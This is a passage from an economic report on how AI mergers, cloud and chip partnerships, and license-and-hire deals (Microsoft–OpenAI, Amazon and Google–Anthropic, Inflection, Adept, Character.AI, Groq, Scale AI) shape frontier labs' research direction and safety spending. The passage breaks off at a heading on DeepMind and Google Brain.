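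Gan also finds that safety progress can encourage racing. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same speed. But they would respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50% to 61%, which would leave the risk at 66%. A developer that buys a good safety startup might likewise use part of the improvement to move faster.

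A merger also combines two companies' resources. Gan's comparison leaves this out because it gives each laboratory the same computing power regardless of how many laboratories there are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the competing companies. As the number of companies grows, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources can improve safety when there are few companies, because the companies then have enough for both. These results give stronger theoretical support to the view that mergers among leading developers would shift research toward safety.

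Most AI deals are not mergers of that kind. When a leading developer buys a small startup, the number of companies in the race stays the same, and the buyer may become a stronger competitor. Mergers within one country also leave foreign rivals in place. The forum post *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues that a single project would probably reduce racing among Western developers, but that its effect on competition with China is unclear.

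Companies might also slow down without merging. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking companies with equal capabilities can both pause as long as they are not too far ahead of safety research. Both may also race, even if safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can, so it is important that each trusts the other to hold back. In a laboratory game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after a rival had just chosen it.

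### Who gives up computing power

Safety and capabilities research need the same chips, so a decision about one affects the other even if customers value them separately. Suppose two developers each have 100 units of computing power and each use 40 to train nearly identical models. After a merger they need only one such model, which frees 40 units. The merged company could use them to test an alternative architecture at a scale neither developer could manage before, to study safety, or to train a larger transformer. It will choose whichever is most profitable, so the extra computing power does not by itself determine which research direction it pursues.

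A company can do more safety research without doing less capabilities research if it uses computing power that would otherwise serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) compares taking computing power from customers with taking it from capabilities research. It models a single laboratory and a regulator that wants to limit both the loss of services and delays to new capabilities. In the main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying new capabilities. The best policy that also cuts capabilities research lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

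The answer changes if capabilities research uses more than about 64% of the computing power. A laboratory then loses less by taking chips for safety from that research than from customers, because customers have little to spare and a small cut to research causes little delay. Gan notes that, in one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the laboratory would lose less by taking the chips from capabilities research. A partnership that moves a laboratory's chips from research to customers could therefore change which activity gives up chips when safety work grows.

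### Whether fewer companies means fewer approaches

The usual argument against consolidation is that independent companies make independent bets. Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance, independently of one another, of deciding to try an unusual architecture. The chance that at least one tries it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. That chance falls to 36% with two developers and 20% with one. This loss could matter more than the merged company's greater resources, because a large budget does not help an approach that nobody funds.

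But competition can also narrow research. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani show that competing researchers crowd into the most valuable problems. Suppose two teams can each work on problem A, worth 100, or problem B, worth 40. Either team is certain to solve the problem it picks, and if both pick the same one, each has an even chance of finishing first and taking the whole reward. A team that joins its rival on A expects 50, more than the 40 it would earn from B, so both work on A and produce a total of 100. A company that owned both teams would put one on each problem and produce 140.

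In *The Direction of Innovation*, Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus conclude that competing companies race toward easy projects and undervalue research whose benefits go largely to others. A merger reduces the racing because the two companies no longer have to beat each other. It also reduces the undervaluing to the extent that the benefits now stay within the merged company.

A merger can therefore widen or narrow research, depending on why the separate companies chose their research directions. If all five developers work on transformers because each is afraid of losing the same customers, a single owner could spread its researchers across more designs. If the developers already disagree about which designs will work, a merger could narrow research by replacing their separate judgements with one.

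### Measurements that would settle the ambiguous predictions

Theory alone cannot settle whether most of these effects are positive or negative, because the answer depends on quantities that researchers have not yet measured well for AI. They could estimate some of these quantities from sales data or experiments with buyers, but would need developers' internal records for others. The table lists the measurement that would help most with each ambiguous prediction.

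| Prediction in doubt | What to measure | How to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| An early lead shuts out alternative architectures | How far usage shifts when one design becomes cheaper, and how much knowledge carries over between designs | Large shifts and little carry-over favour lock-in |
| Progress in capabilities attracts safety research | The extra price buyers pay for the safer of two equally capable models, as capabilities improve | A rising premium indicates complements; no premium means buyers do not reward safety |
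| Fewer developers means a smaller market for safety tools | How the price a developer pays for a tool changes with its number of users | If the price rises in proportion, the market need not shrink |
| A merger raises safety spending | The share of accident costs that falls on the developer before and after the deal | A larger share strengthens the incentive |
| A merger reduces racing | The revenue gained by releasing a model a month before rivals, and the number of comparable rivals left | If the gain stays large and several rivals remain, racing continues |
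| Pooled computing power benefits safety | The share of computing power used for safety before and after the deal, compared with similar developers | A rise relative to the comparison group favours the prediction |
| Fewer developers means fewer approaches | How often one developer funds a design that the others have rejected | Frequent disagreement means a merger loses more variety |

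## How investment and computing partnerships shape an AI lab's research

A company can influence an AI lab's research without merging with it, by attaching conditions to the money and computing power it supplies. The most detailed public account of such conditions comes from FTC staff, who described Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They drew on internal documents they obtained in 2024 from all five companies (in Google's case, from its parent, Alphabet).

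To protect trade secrets, the agency often concealed which company had written a document, so many of its findings concern an unnamed cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power, here one of the three investors). The findings show what the contracts allowed and what some executives hoped to gain, but the staff did not measure any effect on research.

### What a partner can influence without owning the lab

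An AI lab's commitment to buy cloud services from its investor can last for years. In 2023, for example, Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. Such a commitment changes what different kinds of research cost, though it doesn't dictate a research topic, since the lab can use the computing power to train models, serve customers or store data. Suppose a lab has committed to buying 100 units of computing power and its customers use only 70. The other 30 are already paid for, so a large training run costs the lab little extra, while a project that needs ten more researchers still costs ten salaries. If customers want all 100 units, every experiment uses computing power the lab could have sold.

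The choice of chips has longer-lasting effects because a model's software often works with only one type. When the FTC staff wrote their report, developers could use Amazon's and Google's AI chips only through those companies' clouds, so a developer that relied on those chips could not leave the cloud without also changing chips. Even changing clouds alone can be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and its public code suggests that it was still moving them 17 months later. At least one cloud provider saw its partnership as a way to keep a major developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips.

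Partners also get access to a developer's models and methods, sometimes through engineers who work inside the other company. At least one cloud provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. This access can lead the investor to start or stop a research programme. One provider called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Executives at a provider agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI after investing in a developer. One company warned in a document that cloud providers might clone their partners' research, which would give a developer a reason to keep its most original methods out of joint projects.

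Exclusivity can affect research that a developer does with others. After OpenAI and Amazon agreed to work together in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that Azure would still host certain requests to OpenAI's models, even for products that OpenAI developed with Amazon. A related type of clause requires parity between the developer's own service and the partner's cloud. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a model through its own service before releasing it on the partner's cloud, or sell a much better version itself. Such a clause makes research that works only on the developer's own systems less valuable.

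Consultation rights probably have less influence. At least one partnership lets the cloud provider's executives advise the developer, and at least one gives the provider advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. According to FTC staff, partners have used these rights to varying degrees.

An investor can also pay in stages. Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Anthropic* that Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic in April 2026 and said it might invest up to $20 billion more, depending on future milestones. Alphabet has pledged up to $40 billion on similar terms, according to the news site Catenaa. The effect on research depends on the milestones. Suppose that $20 billion depends on a sales target, and that moving a team from safety research to product work raises the chance of meeting it from 60% to 65%. The move then brings in an expected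 0.05 × 20 = $1 billion of investment. The laboratory gains less than that because it has to give up shares in return, but a safety project with no milestone attached may still lose staff to product work. A milestone based on safety tests would instead favor moving staff to safety research.

### Microsoft's limits on its own research

A partnership can restrict the investor's research as well as the developer's. Until October 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred Microsoft from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. The agreement also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. Goldman and Kahn (2025) describe these limits in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, which draws partly on an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, head of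 Microsoft's consumer AI unit since March 2024.

Other accounts differ on the ban's scope. Windows Report's *Mustafa Suleyman Says Microsoft Now Free to Chase AGI* relays that it was meant to last until 2030 and limited Microsoft to smaller models and post-training, the adjustments that follow a model's initial training. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a narrower ban on building AGI with OpenAI's research, which would have left Microsoft free to pursue AGI with its own methods all along.

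The terms that replaced the ban suggest the broader version. Announcing the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it could "now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties." The agreement limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it pursued AGI with OpenAI's intellectual property before anyone had declared AGI. That limit was far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so it was unlikely to constrain Microsoft soon.

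The same agreement loosened some restrictions on OpenAI, in which Microsoft then held a stake of about 27%. It allowed OpenAI to publish the weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs) of models that met certain capability criteria. Publishing weights helps outside interpretability researchers, who need them for their work. The companies revised their agreement again in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

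| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own AGI research | Banned, by most accounts | Permitted | No change announced |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Exclusive; at risk once OpenAI declared AGI | Extended to 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| OpenAI's choice of cloud for its products | Azure for models that other companies build into their software | Azure for those models until AGI; any cloud for other products | Any cloud, but new products normally appear on Azure first |
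| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Share of revenue | Until an expert panel confirms AGI | Until 2030, with a cap, whatever the state of the technology |

Under the original terms, OpenAI's board alone could declare that the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft could then lose access to later models. The two companies therefore had opposite financial interests in whether a research result counted as AGI. The October agreement assigned an independent panel to check any such declaration, and since April OpenAI's payments to Microsoft have not depended on whether it declares AGI.

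The companies remain closely tied even though their contract is looser. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Microsoft therefore still profits from OpenAI's success while developing models that could take some of OpenAI's customers.

### Did the contract hold back a research programme?

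On November 6, 2025, nine days after Microsoft announced the new agreement, Suleyman (2025) introduced the MAI Superintelligence Team in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. The team's goal was to develop AI that far exceeds human performance but stays under human control. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), Microsoft AI's chief scientist Karén Simonyan and other core researchers would shift their focus to this work, and Suleyman was looking for people with more experience in fundamental research.

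The research changed as soon as the contract term lapsed, as one would expect if the term had been holding the work back. Suleyman, who knew the contract, also described the cap on model size as a serious limitation.

But nine days is too short to plan a research programme. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft had been working toward self-sufficiency in AI for about a year, and the team included people it had already hired from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Microsoft may therefore have already decided to build larger models, and then negotiated the new terms so that it could. In that case the old contract could still have delayed the work, but only by months or a year, and the date of the announcement would be little help in estimating the delay.

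Microsoft had other reasons to start the team in late 2025. Meta had reorganised its AI work under the name Superintelligence Labs that June, so Microsoft may have been following a trend. Under the October agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods will lapse in 2030 or when the expert panel confirms AGI, whichever comes first. This gave Microsoft a reason to develop its own methods.

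Even without the ban, Microsoft might have chosen not to train leading models in 2023 or 2024. It could already sell products built on OpenAI's models, and training its own would have cost billions of dollars. The executives who rejected "double-spending" worked for an unnamed cloud provider, but their reasoning applied to Microsoft too.

The computing limit offers a better test than the date. If Microsoft's largest training runs stayed just below the cap and grew soon after it ended, the cap probably limited them. If they used only a tenth of the permitted computing power, a lack of staff, chips or interest is a better explanation for their size. Only Microsoft's internal records could show which is true.

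The range of models Microsoft released afterward is weak evidence of a new research direction. Suleyman expected the team to need "a good year or two" to produce models as capable as the best available. In June 2026 Microsoft released seven models of its own, including ones for image editing, speech and programming, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) presented them as a result of the company's new freedom to compete with OpenAI. But Microsoft had also developed image models, voice models and smaller language models under the old contract.

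The contract probably limited the size of Microsoft's models and kept it from openly pursuing AGI. There is only weak evidence that Microsoft would otherwise have built a similar programme much earlier.

The effect is smaller on the field than on Microsoft. Researchers who joined from OpenAI or Google had probably worked on advanced models already, so the move changed their employer more than their research topic. The new programme could still matter by adding another competitor, since laboratories in Gan's model devote more computing power to capabilities when they have more rivals. It is hard to predict from the programme's stated aims whether it will favour safety. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability, but Suleyman also told Axios that the company was pursuing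 recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make themselves more capable.

### Anthropic's two chip-making partners

OpenAI began with one exclusive cloud provider, while Anthropic has taken money and computing power from both Amazon and Google, which each design their own AI chips. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and run its Claude models. It committed to spending over $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud technology, including two later generations of Trainium. The agreement secures up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity and gives Anthropic the option to buy future generations of the chips.

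The two companies also design chips together. Anthropic tells Annapurna, Amazon's chip unit, what its models need, and Annapurna can use this to plan new versions of Trainium. The lab's research therefore shapes the chips, which later affect what research is cheap to run. In internal documents, one cloud provider compared its partnership to a crystal ball that showed what AI infrastructure would need several years ahead.

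Joint design could create path dependence by making it harder for an alternative architecture to compete. Suppose a new architecture needs 30% fewer calculations than a transformer, but chips designed for transformers perform its calculations at only 60% of their usual speed. Running the new architecture then takes 0.7/0.6 ≈ 1.17 times as long, so it costs about 17% more despite needing fewer calculations. But a partnership with a chip designer could also help a laboratory change architectures, because the laboratory could ask for hardware that suits the new one. The effect depends on what the laboratory's researchers expect to need several years later.

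Anthropic limits its dependence on Amazon by also training models on Google's TPU chips. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, Amazon links tighten* notes that Anthropic runs on all three large clouds and is not committed to any one type of chip. If Amazon raised its prices or tried to impose conditions on research, Anthropic could move some of its work elsewhere.

Using several types of chip creates extra work for engineers, who have to adapt the software to each one. It may also favour conventional architectures, since a new one has to run well on several types before the laboratory can use all its computing power for it. TPUs and Trainium suit much the same kind of model, so using both gives a laboratory more suppliers but doesn't necessarily make its research more varied.

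Neither Amazon nor Google can simply vote to change Anthropic's direction. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned stock market listing, the holders of its non-voting shares are mainly strategic business partners. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board, and the founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Constellation Research cites estimates that Amazon owns a mid-teens percentage of Anthropic and Google a similar share, so both could gain a great deal from the company's success with little formal control over it.

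The size of Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power may influence its research more than any partner's advice. These commitments total roughly $800 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Spread evenly over ten years, they would come to $80 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 corresponds to about $67 billion a year. It had $131 billion on hand and its revenue was growing fast, so it was not close to running out of money. But it has to pay for the computing power even if demand falls, while its customers are free to leave, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. This gives the company a strong reason to favour research that increases sales, whichever cloud provider it has to pay.

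By 2026, Amazon and Microsoft were each backing both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had invested in Anthropic. An investor with stakes in both developers has less reason to help one at the other's expense, but it may also see less need to fund both if they pursue similar research.

### Startups with corporate investors

Two partnerships between Anthropic and its investors, and one between Microsoft and OpenAI, are too few for a statistical test. Large companies in other industries have bought minority stakes in many more startups, and those cases provide some evidence on whether a startup's research moves closer to its investor's.

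Francisco Polidoro and Wei Yang studied 132 biotechnology startups that sold shares to larger companies between 1980 and 2013. They compared the patents of the startups and their investors before and after the deals. Six years after the investment, the startups cited 97% more patents from their partners' technological domains, according to UT Austin, Polidoro's university.

A startup can cite more of its partner's patents without changing direction. If it went from citing 10 of them among 50 patents to citing 20 among 100, the number would double but the share would stay the same. Polidoro and Yang's second measure, an originality score between 0 and 1, is more useful here because it depends on how citations are distributed. A startup scored higher if its patents cited inventions from many technology classes. The usual formula for such a score squares each class's share of the citations and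 subtracts the sum from 1. A startup whose citations are spread equally over four classes scores 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75, while one with 90% in one class and 10% in another scores 0.18.

Before the investment, 15% of the 132 startups had scores below 0.5 and patents that were more similar to those of established companies. Afterward, 26% did, an increase of about 14 startups. Most stayed above 0.5, although their research may have changed in smaller ways.

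According to Polidoro, a small biotechnology company can rarely pay for clinical trials and regulatory approval by itself, so it shifts to products that its partner can easily develop and sell. An AI laboratory that relies on a partner for computing power could similarly choose projects that suit the partner's chips and customers.

Comparing the same startups before and after a deal can exaggerate a partner's influence. Young companies often narrow their research as they get closer to selling a product, with or without a corporate investor. Investors may also choose startups that are already moving toward their field. Suppose a startup does 20% of its research in an investor's field, was already going to raise this to 35%, and reaches 40% after the investment. The share has risen by 20 percentage points, but the partnership caused only 5 of them. And if investors look for unusually original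 startups, many of these will seem less original later because few companies have exceptional ideas every year.

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft illustrates the selection problem in AI. OpenAI published GPT-2, a language model based on the transformer, in February 2019, five months before it announced the partnership. Microsoft's money let OpenAI build much larger models, but OpenAI had already chosen the architecture.

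A larger study, *Corporate venture capital and start-up innovation in the digital age* (Berger, Calligaris and colleagues, 2026), has a better comparison group. It examines corporate venture capital, meaning minority investments by established companies in startups. The researchers linked 240 investment programmes to more than 44,000 startups worldwide, and compared startups that had corporate investors with similar ones that had only ordinary venture capital. According to a summary by the OECD, which published the study, the programmes belonged to 116 large corporations and accounted for roughly 80% of all corporate venture activity.

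After their first corporate investment, the startups filed fewer patents than the comparison group, especially if the investor was in a highly digital industry. But other inventors cited their patents more often, including patents filed before the investment. The investor could not have improved those earlier inventions, so corporate backing seems to draw attention to existing work. Startups with corporate investors were also more likely to be bought, but rarely by the company that had invested in them, so a stake usually doesn't lead to a takeover by that investor.

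The OECD offers two explanations for why patents became fewer but more influential. Large companies may invest in technology that complements their own products, which spreads it more widely at first but discourages more independent research later. Or they may increasingly invest for financial returns, which could concentrate the startups' efforts on fewer, more valuable inventions. Only the first explanation involves a shift toward the investor's interests, and patent and citation counts cannot show which is correct.

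Selection could also affect these results. Corporate investors tended to choose startups with many highly cited patents, and a startup at the peak of its output may decline regardless of investment. Comparing each startup with one that had a similar record reduces this problem, but investors may know about plans that no database contains.

Warg's study of pension-fund rules found that easier funding made startups more independent of large companies. This gives some support to the idea that funding affects direction, because no corporate partner chose which states changed their rules. But the effect was only a few percent, so a doubling of citations to a partner's field is probably a poor guide to how much partnerships redirect research in general.

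### Paying for research that no startup could afford

A partnership may widen the range of research a laboratory can do, even if it also pulls the laboratory toward the investor's interests. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the models then in development cost close to $1 billion each to train, and he expected that to rise to $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Few startups could raise such sums without a very large investor. In 2020 Microsoft had built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI that Microsoft said was among the five largest publicly known in the world. FTC staff found that some partnerships included discounts on computing power that were significantly larger than certain publicly advertised ones.

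This money can pay for safety and interpretability research as well as capabilities research. Some faults may appear only in very large models, so researchers need such a model to study them. Partnerships allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to train models this large without selling themselves to a cloud company. If the realistic alternative was a full acquisition, a partnership left more research decisions with the laboratory. Some companies in the FTC study recognised that the investor might eventually buy the developer, and others were less receptive to the idea.

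A partnership's effect on the variety of AI research depends partly on what the investor would have done without it. If the investor would have spent the money on advertising or returned it to shareholders, the partnership adds research. If the investor gave up its own AI models to avoid paying for both, two separate programmes may have become one larger one.

The developer's computing power may also leave less for other researchers. In 2023 one cloud provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed many chips for short periods to train or adapt their models. Another internal document included a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of the scarce chips. Instead of using 20,000 chips for one training run, a provider could give 100 startups 200 chips each. The startups might try many more ideas, although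 none could test a model that needs all 20,000 at once.

Over time, a developer's commitment can increase the supply of chips because it gives the cloud provider a reason to build more data centres. One provider said it could sell the capacity to others or use it itself if its partner failed to pay. Startups would benefit if the new capacity exceeded what the partner needed. The FTC staff could not tell whether the provider that had turned startups away in 2023 was later able to serve them.

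## What happened to the research when whole AI teams changed hands

Unlike a computing partnership, a license-and-hire deal moves an AI lab's researchers to the buyer. Between March and August 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google made such deals with four AI startups. Each startup survived as a separate company, so a line of research could stop at the startup and continue at the buyer, or the reverse.

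### Four startups compared

Many of the details here come from two legal studies. In *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, a 2026 comment in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, Fridman asks whether American merger law covers deals in which a whole team changes hands. In *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions* (2025), Kazimirov examines what Inflection, Adept and Character.AI did before and after their deals.

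| | Inflection and Microsoft | Adept and Amazon | Character.AI and Google | Covariant and Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research before the deal | Language models and Pi, an emotionally intelligent chatbot | Models that operate ordinary software for the user | Language models for conversations with invented characters | Models that control warehouse robots |
| Payment | $620 million for a licence, $30 million for a promise not to sue | Reports range from $25 million for the licence to at least $330 million in total | $2.7 billion | $380 million |
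| Who moved | Two of three founders and nearly all of about 70 employees | Founders and about two thirds of employees | Both founders and 30 of 130 employees | Founders and about a quarter of employees |
| The startup afterward | Sold models to businesses, then returned to personal AI as well | Had four employees by August 2025 | Built applications on other developers' open models | Continued without its founders |
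| The team's work at the buyer | The Copilot assistant, later Microsoft's largest models | A new laboratory for AI agents | Google's Gemini models | Robotics |

Inflection is the best-documented case, because the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) obtained internal documents from both Inflection and Microsoft. Before Microsoft hired the team, most of Inflection's staff worked on its chatbot, Pi, and the models behind it. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA concluded that the team continued Inflection's plans for consumer products at Microsoft while working on Copilot. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no interest in a second chatbot, Pi's users or the trademark.

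Inflection itself turned to business customers under a new chief executive, Sean White. Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024) reported that it limited free use of Pi that August. By December it had made three acquisitions and was back to about 70 employees, according to Fortune (2024). White planned to focus less on superintelligence and more on practical uses, according to Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025). Inflection AI's *Little by Little, a Little Becomes a Lot* lists work on encrypting models, adapting them to individual businesses and running them efficiently on Intel's chips. The new team also published some papers.

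The CMA found that, before the deal, Inflection had already started a service for business customers and had discussed concentrating on it. The change was not permanent, and by July 2026 Inflection AI was again developing personal AI for everyday life.

Inflection co-founders Suleyman and Simonyan have changed direction at Microsoft too. In March 2026, another executive took over Copilot so that Suleyman could concentrate on building leading models, according to GeekWire. Simonyan was already working on them. This second change probably has more to do with the end of Microsoft's contractual limits on its own research than with the deal that brought the two men there.

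Work on Adept's main research problem continued at Amazon almost unchanged. The startup had raised more than $400 million to build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, but had not released a product to the public. Its chief executive, David Luan, then led a new Amazon laboratory in San Francisco. In March 2025 the laboratory released Nova Act, a model that performs tasks in a web browser.

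Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built chatbots at Google and left in 2021 after the company declined to release one. When they returned to Google, Shazeer became a technical co-leader of Gemini. Character.AI stopped training its own large language models, which it and Google said had become too expensive, and began adapting open ones such as Meta's Llama. Its remaining researchers continued to publish, and in 2025 they described a way to adapt an openly available video model to generate characters that talk in real time.

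Covariant's founders stayed in robotics when they moved to Amazon. The startup had trained models to pick up objects in warehouses, which suited Amazon, and the founders' group there has since also published research on humanoid robots. Fridman cites a *Washington Post* report in which a whistleblower called the company they left behind a "zombie". About three quarters of its employees had not moved to Amazon, so the number of remaining staff is a poor guide to how much research a startup can still do.

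### Research that ended and research that moved

A line of research ends when nobody works on the problem any more, even if the company survives. By this test, Adept's work on agents and Covariant's on robots continued at Amazon, and Inflection's work on consumer chatbots continued at Microsoft for at least two years. Character.AI kept working on characters, but its separate attempt to build a leading language model ended when the researchers joined Gemini, which Google had already launched.

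Kazimirov finds that Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had all planned to build foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) and compete with companies like OpenAI, but concentrated on applications after their deals. The field therefore lost three independent developers of foundation models, even though most of their leading researchers carried on elsewhere.

It probably lost less variety than that number suggests, because all three startups built transformers. The CMA also found that competitors could easily copy many of the features Inflection was developing and did not see its emotional intelligence as a serious threat. The main loss was the chance that one of these companies would later choose a different design.

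Because the licences were non-exclusive, the startups were free to continue their work. But the CMA points out that foundation models and chatbots quickly become obsolete without a skilled team to develop them. An AI company can therefore end a startup's project by hiring its team, without the exclusive rights a drug company would need.

### Inferring a motive from the outcome

Kazimirov asks whether the buyers meant to strengthen their own research or to remove future rivals. He calls a deal's outcome the "best indicator" of the buyer's intent, and also looks for a high price, an exclusive licence or a discontinued product. On this basis he considers Google's deal with Character.AI the most likely to have harmed competition and Amazon's with Adept the least likely, but he concedes that the evidence is ambiguous in all three cases.

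A buyer's motive is hard to infer from what happens to the startup, because losing most of its researchers will usually end a startup's most ambitious work, whatever the buyer intended. Suppose that 20% of buyers want to remove a rival and the rest only want the startup's researchers. If startups stop building models after every deal of the first kind and 90% of those of the second, then seeing one stop raises the probability that its buyer wanted to remove a rival from 20% to only 22%.

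Kazimirov judges the benefits by the models the buyers released afterward: Amazon's Nova, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0. He credits the hired engineers with making this expansion possible. That is doubtful for at least Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0, because Microsoft Research had been developing the Phi series since 2023 and Google had introduced Gemini the same year. Amazon had also sold its own Titan language models since 2023, which weakens Kazimirov's argument that the Adept deal belongs at the harmless end because Amazon had not yet released a foundation model.

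Fridman instead infers from the payments that Microsoft and Google must have been paying for more than a non-exclusive licence, since typical AI licensing deals cost between $500,000 and $50 million a year. Fridman acknowledges that those figures come from licences for data, so the comparison is rough. The comparison supports the view that the buyers were acquiring the core of each business, but does not show whether they wanted to continue its research or stop it.

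Fridman also writes that the deals all targeted successful companies. But the CMA found that Inflection had a very small share of UK chatbot visits and had failed to increase or sustain its number of users, and Kazimirov describes Adept's prospects as doubtful. If these startups would soon have given up training large models, the deals may have preserved research that would otherwise have ended.

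### Chips: Nervana, Habana and Groq

Intel's purchases of two chip startups are the closest match in AI to an overlapping drug project. In 2016 Intel bought Nervana Systems, which was designing chips for neural networks. By late 2019 Intel had one Nervana chip for training models and another for running them. That December it agreed to pay about $2 billion for Habana Labs, an Israeli startup that also had a chip for each task. Less than two months later, Intel stopped developing the Nervana training chip and limited the other to existing commitments.

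Intel's older project overlapped with Habana's as closely as any pair in the drug data, but Intel ended the older project and kept the one it was buying. In a killer acquisition, the buyer instead ends the project it buys. The simplest explanation is that Intel preferred Habana's chips and did not want to pay for both. A study that followed only the newly bought project would have counted a success and missed the project that Intel ended.

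Intel also moved away from Habana's designs. The company sold several generations of Habana's Gaudi chips but missed its $500 million sales target for 2024, and in January 2025 it decided not to sell their planned successor, Falcon Shores. The next chip it announced for running AI models is a graphics processor, which it planned to give customers for testing in the second half of 2026. Naveen Rao, a founder of Nervana, left Intel in 2020 and five years later started Unconventional AI, which is looking for a far more energy-efficient kind of computer for AI. This is a bigger departure from today's hardware than Nervana's chips were.

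Groq's chips differ more from the dominant design, the graphics processor, which constantly spends time fetching data from separate memory chips. Groq's processor keeps the model in memory on the chip, and its software schedules every step in advance. This makes answers very fast, but each chip holds so little data that a large model needs hundreds of them. Groq sold this technology for running models, a market Nvidia led.

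On December 24, 2025, Groq announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive licence to its technology and would hire its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff. CNBC reported a price of $20 billion, almost three times Groq's valuation that September. Groq continued to run its cloud service under a new chief executive.

Nvidia, a dominant company, had paid a high price for the team behind a competing product, so two of Kazimirov's warning signs were present. But it did not shelve the technology. In March 2026 it presented a Groq processor designed to work alongside its own graphics processors, with each handling the part of the task it does best. The research has therefore continued, but its aim has changed from replacing Nvidia's chips to complementing them. This fits the replacement effect, because a complement takes fewer sales from Nvidia's existing chips. It may also be the better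 engineering choice, because few customers could afford enough Groq chips to run the largest models on those alone.

### Meta's research group after the Scale AI deal

Meta's 2025 deal with Scale AI affected research at both companies. Google and OpenAI ended their contracts with Scale because they worried that Meta would see their confidential information, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Google had been Scale's largest customer. Scale cut 200 jobs in July, a month after the deal.

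At Meta, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. It absorbed FAIR, the long-term research group that Yann LeCun had founded in 2013. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI groups, including FAIR, but spared the new team that trained its largest models. LeCun announced the following month that he would leave to start a company.

LeCun had long argued that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence. He favours world models, which learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions. FAIR had worked on these for years, and in June 2025, the same week as the Scale deal, it published V-JEPA 2, which learns from video by predicting the missing parts in a simplified form instead of reconstructing every pixel. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to continue pursuing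 world models.

FAIR was already losing influence before the deal, so the deal may not have caused this split, even though the split came afterwards. FAIR's head, Joelle Pineau, announced in April 2025 that she was leaving, and developers received Meta's Llama 4 models poorly that same month. Meta's leaders probably bought into Scale and reorganised the laboratory for the same reason, to catch up in language models. If so, they might have reorganised it without the Scale deal, under a different leader.

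Meta probably became less committed to world models, though the field as a whole may have become more committed to them. A company with $1 billion and a single research programme could do more for this approach than a group inside Meta that had to compete with language-model teams for computing power. But few researchers could raise that much after leaving a large company.

### DeepMind and Google Brain

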